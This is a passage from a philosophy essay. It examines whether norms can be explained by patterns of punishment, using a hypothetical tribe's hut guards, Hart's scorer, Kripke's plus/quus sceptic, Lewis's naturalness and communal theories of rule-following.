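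The legal theorist Hans Kelsen gives sanctions a much larger place in law, but he too separates what a norm prescribes from what officials do. He holds in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) that coercion matters to law only as an act the legal norm stipulates, whether or not anyone carries it out.

"Deserving" is perhaps too strong a word for what Brandom needs. The woman at the hut made an honest mistake in bad light, and we might think she entered wrongly but did not deserve to be hit with a stick. A spelling mistake deserves a correction at most. It would be safer to say that an action is wrong if some negative response to it would be appropriate. But "appropriate" is as normative as "deserving". A theorist who uses either word in the definition can describe the guards' mistakes correctly, but no longer explains norms in terms of behaviour.

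Critics put a similar choice to Brandom about his own, more elaborate theory. In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) says the main charges against it are reductionism and circularity. He thinks one can read *Making It Explicit* in a way that avoids both, but only by correcting what Brandom says he is doing in the book. A defender of the reinforcement account cannot start from norms for punishing, so she has to look for the guards' mistakes in their behaviour.

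### What the guards would have done

We could look at their dispositions to punish, since the count of 25 wrong entries relied only on actual beatings. Dispositions account for the person who slips in unseen, and for Hart's man who leaves the country, provided the authorities would still punish him if he came back.

They can also help with the five mistaken beatings. Suppose four of the five people had ordinary green leaves, which the guards would have recognised at noon. If the guards' dispositions at noon are what count, these four entered correctly and the guards were wrong to beat them. The fifth person had a leaf from the right kind of tree, but blight had turned it pale, and the guards would have beaten him in any light. On the revised account there were 21 wrong entries and four mistaken beatings, which is much closer to the ordinary description.

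The defender may say that the remaining difference does not matter, because the rule never allowed pale leaves. That may be true, but she has to say the same about every beating that the guards would repeat at noon. Suppose the guards all believe that a certain family forges its leaves, and would beat its members even at noon. On her account, those members enter wrongly whatever they carry. Her account therefore allows the guards to make mistakes at dusk but not at noon.

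She also needs a reason for choosing noon. Noon seems natural to us because people see leaves well in sunlight. But if the tribe recognised the leaf by a scent that faded in the heat, noon would be a bad time to test the guards. We cannot tell which conditions bring out the dispositions that count unless we know what the guards are supposed to detect.

Bribery makes this problem sharper. Suppose one man gives the guards a coin, and they become disposed to let him in without a leaf. Another man gives them a lamp, and they become disposed to let in people with good leaves whom they would otherwise have beaten. Both gifts make the guards less likely to beat somebody, but we say that the coin corrupts their judgement and the lamp improves it. A defender could reply that the gifts differ in a natural way, since the lamp makes the guards more sensitive to leaves and the coin makes them less so.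 That is true, but it helps only if the guards should be sensitive to leaves, and at a hut that charged for admission they ought to respond to the coin.

Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, imagines a stream of cars whose drivers sound their horns to express disapproval. We could describe each driver's dispositions by listing the conduct that would make her sound her horn. One driver, for instance, does so whenever another car tries to overtake her. The list describes what each driver holds against the others without using normative words, but nothing on it implies that the driver who objects to all overtaking is wrong to object.

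Marchettoni uses this example against Brandom. He thinks that normative attitudes, as Brandom describes them, are dispositions of this sort, and that Brandom therefore cannot make sense of objective statuses beyond what individuals hold correct. Whether or not he is right about Brandom, the conclusion holds for an account that consists only of such a list.

### Punishing the guards

A defender can also add another level of punishment. Suppose that elders watch the guards and beat any guard who beats somebody who had a good leaf. A guard can then be wrong to beat someone in the same way that a person can be wrong to enter the hut.

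This does not clear the five people. The guards beat them, so by premise 2 they were wrong to enter, and the elders are now beating guards for punishing wrong actions. The elders' punishments can make the guards' beatings wrongful without making them misjudged. To allow for misjudged beatings, the defender must also change premise 2, for example by saying that an entry is wrong if the guards punish it and the elders do not punish the guards for doing so.

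If the elders make no mistakes, the revised account gives the ordinary result of 20 wrong entries and five mistaken beatings. But elders can make mistakes too. Suppose they punish the guards for four of the five mistaken beatings but overlook the fifth, and also punish them for two of the 20 correct beatings.

| | Ordinary description | Guards only | Guards and elders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 20 | 25 | 19 |
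| Mistaken beatings by guards | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Mistakes by elders | 3 | no elders | 0 |

The account now counts 19 entries as wrong, 18 by people without the right leaf and one by a person with it. It also counts two people without a leaf as having entered correctly, so it misclassifies three people in all. It misclassified five when only the guards counted. Adding the elders therefore improves the results and makes it possible for the guards to be wrong. But the elders themselves cannot be wrong. On this account, the two people without a leaf entered correctly because the elders beat the guards who had beaten them.

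A council that punished the elders could correct some of these errors, but somebody would then need to correct the council. However many levels the defender adds, the account allows for misjudged punishments at every level except the highest. Extra levels are useful if the people higher up judge better than those below them, but the defender cannot claim this of the highest level, because on this account its members have nothing to judge correctly or incorrectly.

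There might be no highest level, because the guards might punish the elders. If only actual punishments count, one punishment in any dispute still comes last. Nobody punishes it, so it counts as correct, and it settles whether each earlier punishment was correct. If dispositions to punish count, there may be no last punishment. The guards would punish the elders for punishing them, the elders would punish the guards for that, and so on. The definition then doesn't determine whether the entry was wrong. The entry was wrong only if the guards' beating was correct, and the beating was correct only if the elders' punishment of it was not, which depends on the next punishment in an endless series.

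### The scorer's last word

Real institutions avoid such quarrels by giving someone the authority to make final rulings. Hart argues that this authority doesn't make the person infallible. He imagines a game played at first without an official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and usually agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final.

From then on, there is a sense in which "the score is what the scorer says it is". If the scorer is drunk, or makes an honest mistake, he may record a run in cricket when the batsman never moved. The run counts, whatever the players think. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can, so his ruling is wrong even though it is final.

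Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. People might enjoy playing it if the scorer were fairly regular in his choices. But it would make no sense to ask whether he had got the score right, and the players' statements about the score could only be predictions of his ruling.

The reinforcement account turns every norm into what Hart calls a game of scorer's discretion, in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. This explains why the woman's confidence at the hut became a bad forecast and why adding levels of punishment did not work. As Hart says, appeals have to end somewhere, and a theory of norms can include a final judge without being flawed. A final judge can still be wrong if there is a rule for her to misapply. But on the reinforcement account, the tribe's top elders could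 not be wrong, because the rule consisted entirely of their punishments.

Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, argues that the contrast between finality and infallibility leads to a contradiction when applied to judicial decisions, because it implies that it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. He considers three ways out and concludes that none supports separating the two. The contradiction seems avoidable in a game, at least. The scorer breaks the scoring rule when he records the imaginary run, but when the players accept it they are following a different rule, which requires them to abide by his rulings. This may not satisfy a lawyer who thinks that a legal system has a single standard of correctness, but the objection to the reinforcement account only requires that the contrast hold in a game.

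Sometimes an official's decision does make something correct. Hart thinks that rules have a settled core and an open margin, where the scorer or judge has to choose. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, he accepts that judges have discretion but denies that it goes far enough to turn judging into scorer's discretion. If somebody arrived at the hut with a leaf from a hybrid tree, the guards' response might well settle whether such leaves were acceptable. The reinforcement account may be right about cases like this one, but it wrongly treats the five people with good leaves in the same way.

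Hart also thinks a rule can survive only so much misapplication. Players are still playing cricket after a few bad rulings, but not if the scorer ignores the scoring rule most of the time and they put up with it. Judges have to adhere to a standard for it to exist, but this does not mean that any of them made it. So if the guards beat five of the 80 people whose leaves are good, they have made mistakes, but if they beat 70 of the 80 year after year and nobody minded, the rule would have changed. There is no exact number at which this happens.

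Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, argues that Hart had no theory that rules are social practices, or at least follow from them, though many readers attribute one to him. On Adams's reading, Hart is only pointing out differences here between following a rule and acting from a shared regularity, to remove a mistaken picture of legal authority. If Adams is right, the scorer is a good example of someone whose final ruling can be wrong, but we cannot use him to explain how the scoring rule comes to exist.

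### Natural accounts that survive

According to Premise 2, being wrong is the same as being treated as wrong. We can reject this and still explain norms entirely in terms of what people do. For example, the correct spelling of an English word presumably depends on how people write and what they correct, but a teacher can still cross out a correctly spelled word by mistake. Correctness can depend on everybody's behaviour taken together without each person's verdict being correct.

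Such an account can pass the test that the reinforcement account failed. Suppose that an entry is wrong if the guards beat people more often than not for entries of that kind. They beat all 20 people who enter without the right leaf, and five of the 80 who enter with it, or about 6 per cent. So entering without the leaf is wrong, and entering with it is correct. This gives 20 wrong entries and five mistaken beatings, as in the ordinary description, using only counts of beatings and facts about leaves. The account also keeps premise 1, because a guard still treats an entry as wrong by beating the person who made it, but whether he is right depends on what the guards do in other cases.

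Other natural accounts might compare each beating with the purpose for which somebody trained the guards. The collapse argument does not refute any of these accounts, since none of them identifies being wrong with being punished. But the account that counts beatings has another difficulty. We sorted the entries by leaf. Suppose six of the 80 people with good leaves arrived after dark, including the five whom the guards beat. If we sort by both leaf and light, most entries with a good leaf after dark ended in a beating. All six were then wrong, including the one that the guards let pass, and the five beatings were correct after all. The counts are the same either way, and they do not determine how we should sort the entries.

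## Which rule does a history of punishments enforce?

Sorting the hut's entries by leaf alone and sorting them by leaf and light gave different verdicts on the same beatings. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke used the example of a sum to argue that any record of behaviour can be sorted in infinitely many ways, and asked what could make one of them right. He presents this as Wittgenstein's argument, or at least as that argument struck him.

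### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has added many numbers in her life, all of them smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125, checks her working and gets 125 again. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but he claims that she has never used "+" for addition. She has used it for another function, "quus", which Kripke writes as ⊕ and defines like this:

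- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

When she wrote 22 as the answer to 12 + 10, she was right for both plus and quus. The same is true of every other sum she has done. So if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she can't tell from her past answers whether to write 125 or 5.

Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. He lets her remember her whole life perfectly and cite anything in her behaviour or her mind, so he is asking what settles what she meant, not how she can know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anybody means by "+", and it is the right thing to write if "+" means plus. The sceptic disputes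 only the second. He begins with her past use because he needs words with a settled meaning to state his case, but if nothing made "+" mean plus in the past, the same is true of her present use.

The missing fact must pick out addition rather than quus, and it must show why she is justified in answering 125.

She might reply that she learned a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount". Quounting a heap gives the same result as counting it, unless somebody made the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the result is 5. This is the regress of rules again. Kripke goes through about ten candidates, including mental images and a special feeling of meaning plus, and rejects them all.

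### What a person would say

Perhaps the woman meant plus because she would have answered "125" if asked yesterday, just as Wittgenstein's teacher would have answered "1002". On this view, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum, and to mean quus is to be disposed to give the "quum". Kripke has three objections to this view.

One problem with appealing to a person's dispositions is that they are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore define a new function that agrees with addition for all pairs of numbers she is disposed to add and gives 5 for the rest. Everything she would ever say fits both functions. A defender may ask what she would say if she lived long enough and had a big enough brain. Kripke answers that we have no idea. A person given extra brain matter might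 go mad, or start answering by a rule like the sceptic's. Assuming that she would carry out her intentions guarantees that she would give the sum only if she intends to add, which is what the defender has to show.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover endless cases. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Paul Boghossian's objection that the glass could break there without having changed first, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world champion.

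Kripke's second objection is that people have dispositions to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer "28" when asked for 19 + 19. We would say he is adding badly. But if he means whatever function his answers fit, he is correctly computing a different function, addition without carrying. More refined accounts count only some of his dispositions, as the defender who wanted to test the guards at noon did.

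The third objection is that a disposition concerns what the woman *will* say, while what she meant by "+" settles what she *should* say. Kripke thinks almost all the other objections come down to this one, but it is also the most disputed. Nearly everyone agrees that if "+" means plus, 125 is correct and 5 is not, but several philosophers, including Hattiangadi, deny that this amounts to a prescription. What follows relies only on the difference between correct and incorrect.

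Brandom generalizes the second objection by remarking that nobody ever violates his own dispositions. The man who answers "28" does what he is disposed to do. So does someone who slips only when she is tired, because her slip shows how she is disposed to answer in that state. In a passage Hattiangadi quotes in *Making It Implicit*, Brandom concludes that if an action is right because a person is disposed to do it, the distinction between right and wrong is lost.

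### Two rules for the hut

A record of punishments has the same weakness as a record of sums. To keep the guards' mistakes out of the picture, suppose that a lamp now hangs at the door of the hut. For a hundred years the guards have beaten everyone who entered without the right leaf and nobody else. Here are two rules that they might have been enforcing:

- The leaf rule: enter only with a leaf.
- The eclipse rule: enter only with a leaf, except during a total eclipse of the sun, when you must carry a feather instead.

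Suppose there has been no total eclipse since the tribe built the hut. Today one occurs, and a woman walks into the hut with a leaf.

| Entry | What the guards have done | Leaf rule | Eclipse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a leaf, no eclipse | Let the person in | Correct | Correct |
| Without a leaf, no eclipse | Beat the person | Wrong | Wrong |
| With only a leaf, eclipse | No case yet | Correct | Wrong |
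| With only a feather, eclipse | No case yet | Wrong | Correct |

The rules all fit every past beating but differ on the woman's case. Ten times as many beatings would not show which rule was being enforced, because they would all have happened in ordinary daylight or at night.

A record of punishments is compatible with a vast number of rules. Real entries differ in many respects, but suppose they differed in only ten, each a yes-or-no matter such as whether the person has a leaf, whether she has a feather and whether there is an eclipse. There would then be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of entry, and a rule would have to allow or forbid each of them. If the guards have dealt with 100 kinds, 924 remain open, so 2⁹²⁴ different rules fit the record. If the woman's entry is of a new kind, exactly half of those rules forbid it. Whether or not the guards punish her, their response will rule out half of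 the rules and leave 2⁹²³, and the same question will arise with the next new kind of entry.

Even this assumes that the guards respond to her correctly. If they let her in, they may have followed the leaf rule or broken the eclipse rule by mistake. We therefore cannot use their response today to work out which response the past beatings made correct.

The guards' dispositions seem more helpful. Presumably they would have let her in if there had been an eclipse yesterday, and this counts against the eclipse rule. Dispositions are finite, but this matters less here than in arithmetic. We could invent a rule that differs from the leaf rule only for people who arrive after the last guard has died, but the tribe can tolerate some uncertainty about those people.

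The guards' dispositions to make mistakes are a greater difficulty. Suppose again that the guards would beat members of a certain family even if their leaves were good. The only rule that fits their dispositions exactly is "enter only with a leaf, and only if you do not belong to that family", and under that rule, beating family members who enter is never a mistake. A defender who wants to count those beatings as mistakes must accept a rule that fits the dispositions less closely, and several rules do. Brandom therefore does not think that dispositions can rescue an account based on regularities from what he calls the gerrymandering objection, that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many incompatible rules.

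Gerrymandering also affects the definition of reinforcement, which assumes that we know what type of action a response follows. A beating follows one particular entry, but that entry belongs to several types. It is an entry without a leaf, an entry without a leaf when there is no eclipse, and perhaps an entry with the left foot first. We found that the beatings reduced entry among people without leaves, but we had chosen to count that group. Brandom himself says that there is no such thing as "the regularity that is being reinforced" by a set of responses, or even by dispositions to respond.

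A defender could try to identify the rule from what the beaten person does afterwards. If he brings a leaf in all weathers and during eclipses, perhaps the guards have taught him the leaf rule. But if the rule they enforce is whatever he learns from them, he cannot learn the wrong one. Two people may also learn different rules from the same beatings, just as Wittgenstein imagined people reacting differently to the same order and training.

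Hattiangadi uses this problem against Brandom's own theory. She imagines two creatures, John and Emma, who live in a community with norms but without thoughts or concepts. John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances, which she later does. On Brandom's theory, she has treated him as having made a commitment and broken it. Hattiangadi asks whether he was committed to saying "that's not blue" or "that's not grue". (The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue.) Emma cannot have had either in mind, because she has no thoughts, and Brandom has already rejected the answer that her dispositions settle the matter. If we gave her thoughts, she would have to grasp a rule correctly, and the regress would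 start again.

Hattiangadi considers the reply that we, who describe the creatures, supply the pattern. An anthropologist does something similar when she interprets a distant people by her own standards. But Brandom wants norms in practice to come before explicit judgements, and this reply would make the norms of creatures who cannot speak depend on our explicit judgements. Hattiangadi concludes that his theory is at best a sophisticated dispositional account.

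### Why these are two objections

The gerrymandering objection and the collapse argument are easy to confuse because both seem to end with no difference between right and wrong. The gerrymandering objection is that punishments do not fix a unique rule. According to the collapse argument, the punishers could not make mistakes even if their punishments did fix a unique pattern. Kripke's discussion of dispositions contains both. His argument that dispositions are finite is about gerrymandering, while his example of a man who forgets to carry when adding raises the problem of collapse for a single person.

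The second problem remains even without the first. Imagine a game of scorer's discretion on a board with two white squares and two black ones. A player puts a counter on a square, and the scorer decides whether to award a point. Suppose he awards points for white squares and never for black ones, and no other difference between moves matters. A complete list of his responses has four entries, which leaves no untried square where two rules could give different results. But he still cannot make a mistake, since awarding a point for a black square would also have been correct.

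The account based on how often the guards beat people for each kind of entry has the opposite problem, because it allows for mistakes but doesn't tell us how to sort the entries to find them. If we sort by leaf, the guards made five mistakes, all of them beatings. If we sort by leaf and light, they made one, when they let in the sixth person who came after dark with a good leaf. The account therefore survives the collapse argument, but it can't settle whether the five beatings were mistakes.

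Critics of the reinforcement account should therefore be careful about which objection they use. Gerrymandering is a problem for everyone who thinks that people mean plus by "+", whatever their theory of norms. If there is a general solution, a defender of the reinforcement account may be able to use it too. The collapse argument applies to her account because of how she explains wrongness, and it does not depend on gerrymandering.

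### Are some patterns more natural than others?

The eclipse rule looks artificial, and most people would say that the guards were obviously enforcing the leaf rule. David Lewis thought that such reactions are right and that a theory of properties should explain why. He gives his explanation in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983).

Lewis holds that for any set of actual and possible things, there is a property that all and only its members have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. But he thinks some properties are more natural than others. To use an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, he would call being negatively charged much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

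Lewis uses this ranking to answer a puzzle about meaning that he finds in Hilary Putnam's work. If a theory is consistent and the world is big enough, we can interpret the theory's words in countless ways that make it true. We cannot rule out the strange interpretations by announcing what we mean, because the words of the announcement can be reinterpreted too. Lewis concludes that something we did not stipulate must help to fix what our words refer to. He thinks natural things and properties are more "eligible" to be meant. He compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is much easier to refer to because the density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly at his edges, but not at the chunk's.

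Naturalness is a matter of degree, and Lewis weighs it against other things, such as how well an interpretation fits what people do. A person can mean *grue*, as Lewis does when he writes about it. But if two interpretations are otherwise equally good, the more natural one is right.

He applies this to Kripke's sceptic later in the same paper. Someone who "quadds" large numbers, unlike someone who adds them, stops going on in the same way as before, and nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. Neither function is perfectly natural, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", so the woman meant plus. The eclipse rule is worse than the leaf rule for the same reason, so the guards were enforcing the leaf rule.

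It is uncertain whether Lewis meant all this as a theory of meaning, but the idea deserves consideration even if he didn't. *Lewis on magnetism* argues that he never settled on the theory of reference in this part of the paper. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* treats the slogan that meaning is use plus naturalness as a fallible rule of thumb.

Some objections to Lewis's appeal to naturalness are stronger for arithmetic than for the hut example. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) draws on Kripke to argue that no physical thing follows a mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone. But the leaves of one kind of tree do resemble each other in ways that matter to a biologist. Another objection, based on remarks by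 Kripke and Crispin Wright, is that the woman knows she means plus without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. This hardly matters for the guards, who may have no opinion about what they are enforcing. In 2023 James Shaw proposed a version that uses ordinary ideas of regularity instead of Lewis's ranking of properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of our clearly good answers.

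Naturalness alone cannot determine which rule people follow, because people sometimes adopt unnatural rules. From 1904 to 2096, every fourth year is a leap year. Someone who had only the calendars for those years would expect 2100 to be a leap year too, but the rule makes an exception for most years that end a century. Lewis can accept this because the people who reformed the calendar wrote the exception down, and a rule's fit with what they did outweighs its naturalness. His proposal works best for choosing between rules that fit equally well.

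It is less clear that naturalness explains what makes an action correct. In Lewis's answer to Kripke, naturalness helps determine what the woman intends, and she makes a mistake if she fails to do it, as when she intends to add but writes 124. But on the reinforcement account, the guards need not intend anything. Naturalness can only select a pattern in their beatings, and if that pattern has to fit every beating, none of them can be a mistake.

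A defender could use naturalness more boldly and say that an entry is wrong if it is forbidden by the most natural rule that fits *nearly* all of the guards' responses. For the guards who beat five people with good leaves, this is presumably the leaf rule, so those five beatings were mistakes. The proposal offers an answer to both objections in terms of what the guards do and how things resemble each other, because we no longer have to choose how to sort the entries and being wrong is no longer the same as being punished.

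But the proposal counts every departure from the natural pattern as a mistake. Suppose that in one tribe the guards beat everyone without a leaf, except five women carrying newborn babies. In another tribe they beat everyone without a leaf, and also five members of an unpopular family who have good leaves. In both tribes, the leaf rule is the simplest rule that fits nearly everything the guards do. The proposal therefore implies that the first tribe's guards were wrong to let the mothers in, just as the second tribe's guards were wrong to beat the family members. Most of us would say that the first tribe has a rule with an exception.

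The two sets of guards depart from the simple pattern equally often, so we cannot use naturalness to tell which departures are exceptions and which are errors. Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that Lewis's answer to Kripke has a related defect, since naturalness might single out addition without accounting for the normative side of meaning. To tell the tribes apart, we would probably ask how their members react when shown the facts. If people in the second tribe are ashamed when they see that the family's leaves were good, the beatings were mistakes. If nobody in the tribe would object, it is hard to say why beating the family is not part of the tribe's rule.

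## Can a whole community be wrong about its own rules?

The guards who beat an unpopular family are easier to call mistaken if other people in the tribe would object. If nobody would object, several philosophers think there is no further question about whether the guards are mistaken. On their view, a person goes wrong by departing from what her community agrees on, and the community has no other standard to meet.

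We can amend premise 2 of the collapse argument so that an entry is wrong if most members of the tribe treat it as wrong, or would do so. This at least allows a guard to make a mistake. Suppose one guard, alone at the door at dusk, beats a woman whose leaf is good, and 55 of the tribe's 60 members would have let her in. The woman entered correctly and the guard misjudged her, however sure he was. Unlike Wittgenstein's diarist, he can find this out, because other people will tell him. The amended premise still refers only to what people do and would do.

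But step 3 of the argument changes too. If most of the tribe treats an entry as wrong, it is wrong, so the tribe as a whole can never punish anyone by mistake.

### Agreement in place of a missing fact

In his "sceptical solution", Kripke accepts that no fact makes it true that the woman means plus rather than quus by "+". He thinks people can still talk about what she means, and he describes when they are entitled to say that someone means addition and why it is useful to say so. The woman may say it of herself if she feels confident about how to go on, though others may correct her. Others may say it of her if her answers agree with theirs often enough. A customer who lets a grocer add up the bill relies on this kind of agreement.

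If we consider the woman entirely on her own, her confidence is the only test left. Kripke thinks that if we describe Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our tests to him. He doesn't infer from Crusoe's isolation that Crusoe can't follow rules.

Pettit objects that this makes "following a rule" an honorific. The phrase may express approval of someone who conforms to established habits, but it doesn't imply that she adjusts her answers in order to conform to anything.

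Kripke also warns against reading his solution as a definition of the right answer. To say that 125 is correct because nearly everyone would give that answer would be a social version of the dispositional theory he had rejected, and open to some of the same criticisms. So he doesn't hold the view in the amended premise.

In *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), Crispin Wright challenges the idea that a word's meaning settles in advance what it would be right to say, whether or not anyone ever looks into the matter. He argues that a single speaker can make sense of using a word correctly only by reference to an agreement that she could secure from others. On his account, a speaker can be out of step with the community, but "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet."

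The sociologist David Bloor defended a similar view in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997). He holds that past uses of a word never determine the next one, so people settle each new case as they come to it. Rules are institutions, like money. A metal disc is a coin because people treat it as one, and their belief that it is a coin is partly about this shared practice, which such beliefs sustain. For Bloor, the consensus provides a standard outside each individual's mind for judging her use of a word, but there is no similar standard for judging the consensus itself.

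### Does a crowd do better than one person?

In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), Blackburn argues that appealing to a community instead of one person doesn't answer the sceptic. Its members have also given only finitely many answers and have finite dispositions, so the sceptic can still ask whether *they* mean plus or quus. If no one in the tribe has ever seen an eclipse, 60 people's agreement rules out the eclipse rule no better than one person's habits do.

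Blackburn also thinks that a single person could supply whatever a group supplies. If 60 people can correct each other at one time, one person can correct herself at 60 different times. Wittgenstein's remark about someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true seems to count against this. But if the same teacher trained all 60 people, consulting them may also be like buying 60 copies. Pettit thinks it conceivable, though unlikely, that an isolated person would notice that her responses vary, discover what interferes with them, and then try to track the property that shows up when nothing interferes.

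In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), John McDowell objects that if the community has no standard to meet, norms disappear altogether, even for individuals. On Wright's account, the guard at dusk did something that 55 other people would not have done. This is a mistake only if those 55 would have been right to let the woman in, and Wright has said that they would have been neither right nor wrong. The guard and the 55 therefore only differ from each other, and all that sets the 55 apart is that there are more of them.

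A defender may reply that the majority's view matters because the majority can punish the guard. But then the majority has the same role as the elders, and to say that the guard is mistaken is only to say that they punish him.

McDowell gives the community a role. He thinks that people who have grown up in a shared practice can hear what others mean in what they say, without interpreting noises. They agree in applying concepts, so we can't fully describe their agreement without using normative words. On this view, correctness can be independent of anyone's verdict, but McDowell gives up the attempt to explain norms in terms of behaviour described without normative words.

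### Who gets a vote?

In *Making It Explicit* (pages 37 to 41), Brandom objects to communal theories' assumption that a community can assess things at all. He argues that only people can do that, and they often disagree. A theorist who appeals to "the tribe's response" therefore has to say how to get it from the responses of its members.

Suppose we decide by majority vote, which seems the obvious way, whether the guards should beat members of the unpopular family who carry good leaves. The family makes up 12 of the tribe's 60 members, and all 12 object. Of the other 48, 28 approve and 20 object. If everyone has a vote, the beatings are mistakes by 32 votes to 28, but if the family has no vote, they are correct by 28 to 20. The answer therefore depends on who counts as a member of the community, which seems to be a question about who is entitled to a say. That is itself a normative question,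 and the tribe is probably divided on it along the same lines.

Appealing to experts raises the same problem. The tribe may leave hard cases to an old woman who knows trees, and her verdict might outweigh those of the other 59. But an expert is someone others *ought* to defer to, not just someone they do defer to. Brandom concludes that "member" and "expert" are already normative terms.

A defender could define membership in natural terms, for example as having been born within a day's walk of the hut. That would settle the vote, but so would many other definitions, some with a different result. The defender would still have to explain why being born near the hut gives someone's reactions authority over the guards.

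### Banknotes and the digits of pi

For some norms, the communal account is plausible. If almost everyone starts wearing narrow trousers and thinks wide ones look dated, narrow trousers are in fashion. It would be odd to say that the whole population has misjudged the fashion. Similarly, if people everywhere stop accepting a certain kind of banknote, it stops being money.

Even so, a community can be wrong about particular cases. Every shopkeeper in the country may accept a good enough forgery, but it is still a forgery. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the American philosopher John Searle distinguished a kind of thing, such as money, from a single item of that kind. People's acceptance makes a kind of thing money, but whether a single note is of that kind depends on where it came from, and everyone who handles it can be mistaken about that.

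People can also be wrong about what they collectively accept. Every trader in a market may think a silver coin buys ten loaves, because they all remember last year's prices, even though it buys an average of eight in their current trades. The coin's value depends on those trades, not on what the traders believe about them. So even where acceptance determines what is correct, we have to specify what kind of acceptance we mean.

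Arithmetic is a much harder case for the communal account. In 1873 the English mathematician William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, but he had gone wrong at the 528th. Nobody noticed until D. F. Ferguson recalculated the digits in the 1940s, so for about seventy years everyone who had a belief about the 528th digit was wrong.

Wright can reply that he was talking about assent that people *could* secure. In 1900, mathematicians would have agreed on the right digit if they had repeated the calculation carefully. This is a good reply, but it makes the community's standard depend on its dispositions under favourable conditions, and we have seen the trouble with choosing those conditions. "Carefully" can't mean "so as to get the right digit", though it might mean that several people must reach the same result by different methods. Even then, some decimal places of π are so remote that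 no person or machine will ever reach them. On a strict communal account, no digit is correct there, and few mathematicians would accept this.

Factual description raises the same problem in a more ordinary way. Suppose a second kind of tree, with almost identical leaves, spread into the valley a generation ago, and everyone in the tribe has accepted its leaves ever since. Nobody has made a mistake if the rule is about how the leaf looks, but everybody has if it is about the kind of tree the tribe's founders planted, and a botanist could show them. The tribe's practice may determine which of these rules it has, but not which kind of tree a leaf came from.

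Wittgenstein makes a similar distinction when an imagined critic asks whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true and false (§241). He answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is not an agreement in opinions. On this reading, people's shared use of "leaf" and "tree" determines what question they are asking, and the correct answer depends on the world. Kripke's sceptic would ask how their shared use determines any question about leaves they have never seen. But that is the gerrymandering problem, and treating their opinions as infallible doesn't solve it.

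### What disagreement shows

Pettit gives the community a different role. He asks how creatures much like us, whom he calls humanoids, might come to follow basic rules, which are rules for applying terms they cannot define. At first they are only sensitised to patterns. *Pettit's Wittgenstein* gives the example of a pigeon that learns in this way to peck at pear-shaped boxes when a seed rewards each peck, but has no idea of pear shapes as a kind. The humanoids also hunt and play together, which requires them to pay attention to kinds of animal and activity. They start to use signs for these kinds, such as "tigroo" for a certain kind of animal.

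The humanoids in Pettit's example aren't following a rule yet. If one calls an animal a "tigroo" and another doesn't, they may just walk away without settling who is right. As far as each is concerned, a tigroo is whatever strikes him as one. Each is playing his own game of spotting tigroos, which Pettit describes as one "that they cannot lose".

The change comes when they teach one another. A teacher and a learner assume that they are both trying to detect the same pattern and that both generally can. If they then disagree about an animal, they can't both be right, so they take the disagreement as a sign that one of them isn't operating properly. Either something such as distance has limited the evidence available to him, or something has distorted his perception of it. Pettit thinks they will work out who is wrong by asking what best explains the disagreement. The most obvious method is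 to see what most others say, and someone who finds himself in the minority will usually correct himself.

The humanoids' reason for deferring to the majority differs from the one in Wright's view. They treat the majority's judgment as good evidence about the animal, and aren't just trying to use words in the same way as everyone else. According to Pettit, the majority is necessarily reliable about more or less arbitrary conventions, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. In other cases it is reliable for empirical reasons. For example, if one person sees a colour differently from everyone else, he is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one who sees it properly.

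A method that is reliable for empirical reasons can fail. Suppose three guards judge leaves independently, and each is right nine times in ten. The majority will be right about 97 times in 100, and all three will be wrong together only once in 1,000. But at dusk the same bad light affects all of them, so their mistakes are no longer independent, and the majority may be little more reliable than a single guard. Pettit adds that the humanoids will learn to recognise such hindrances and name them. They can then say, without taking a vote, that everyone misjudged a leaf last night because of the light. His account therefore allows that a whole community can be wrong, at least for a time.

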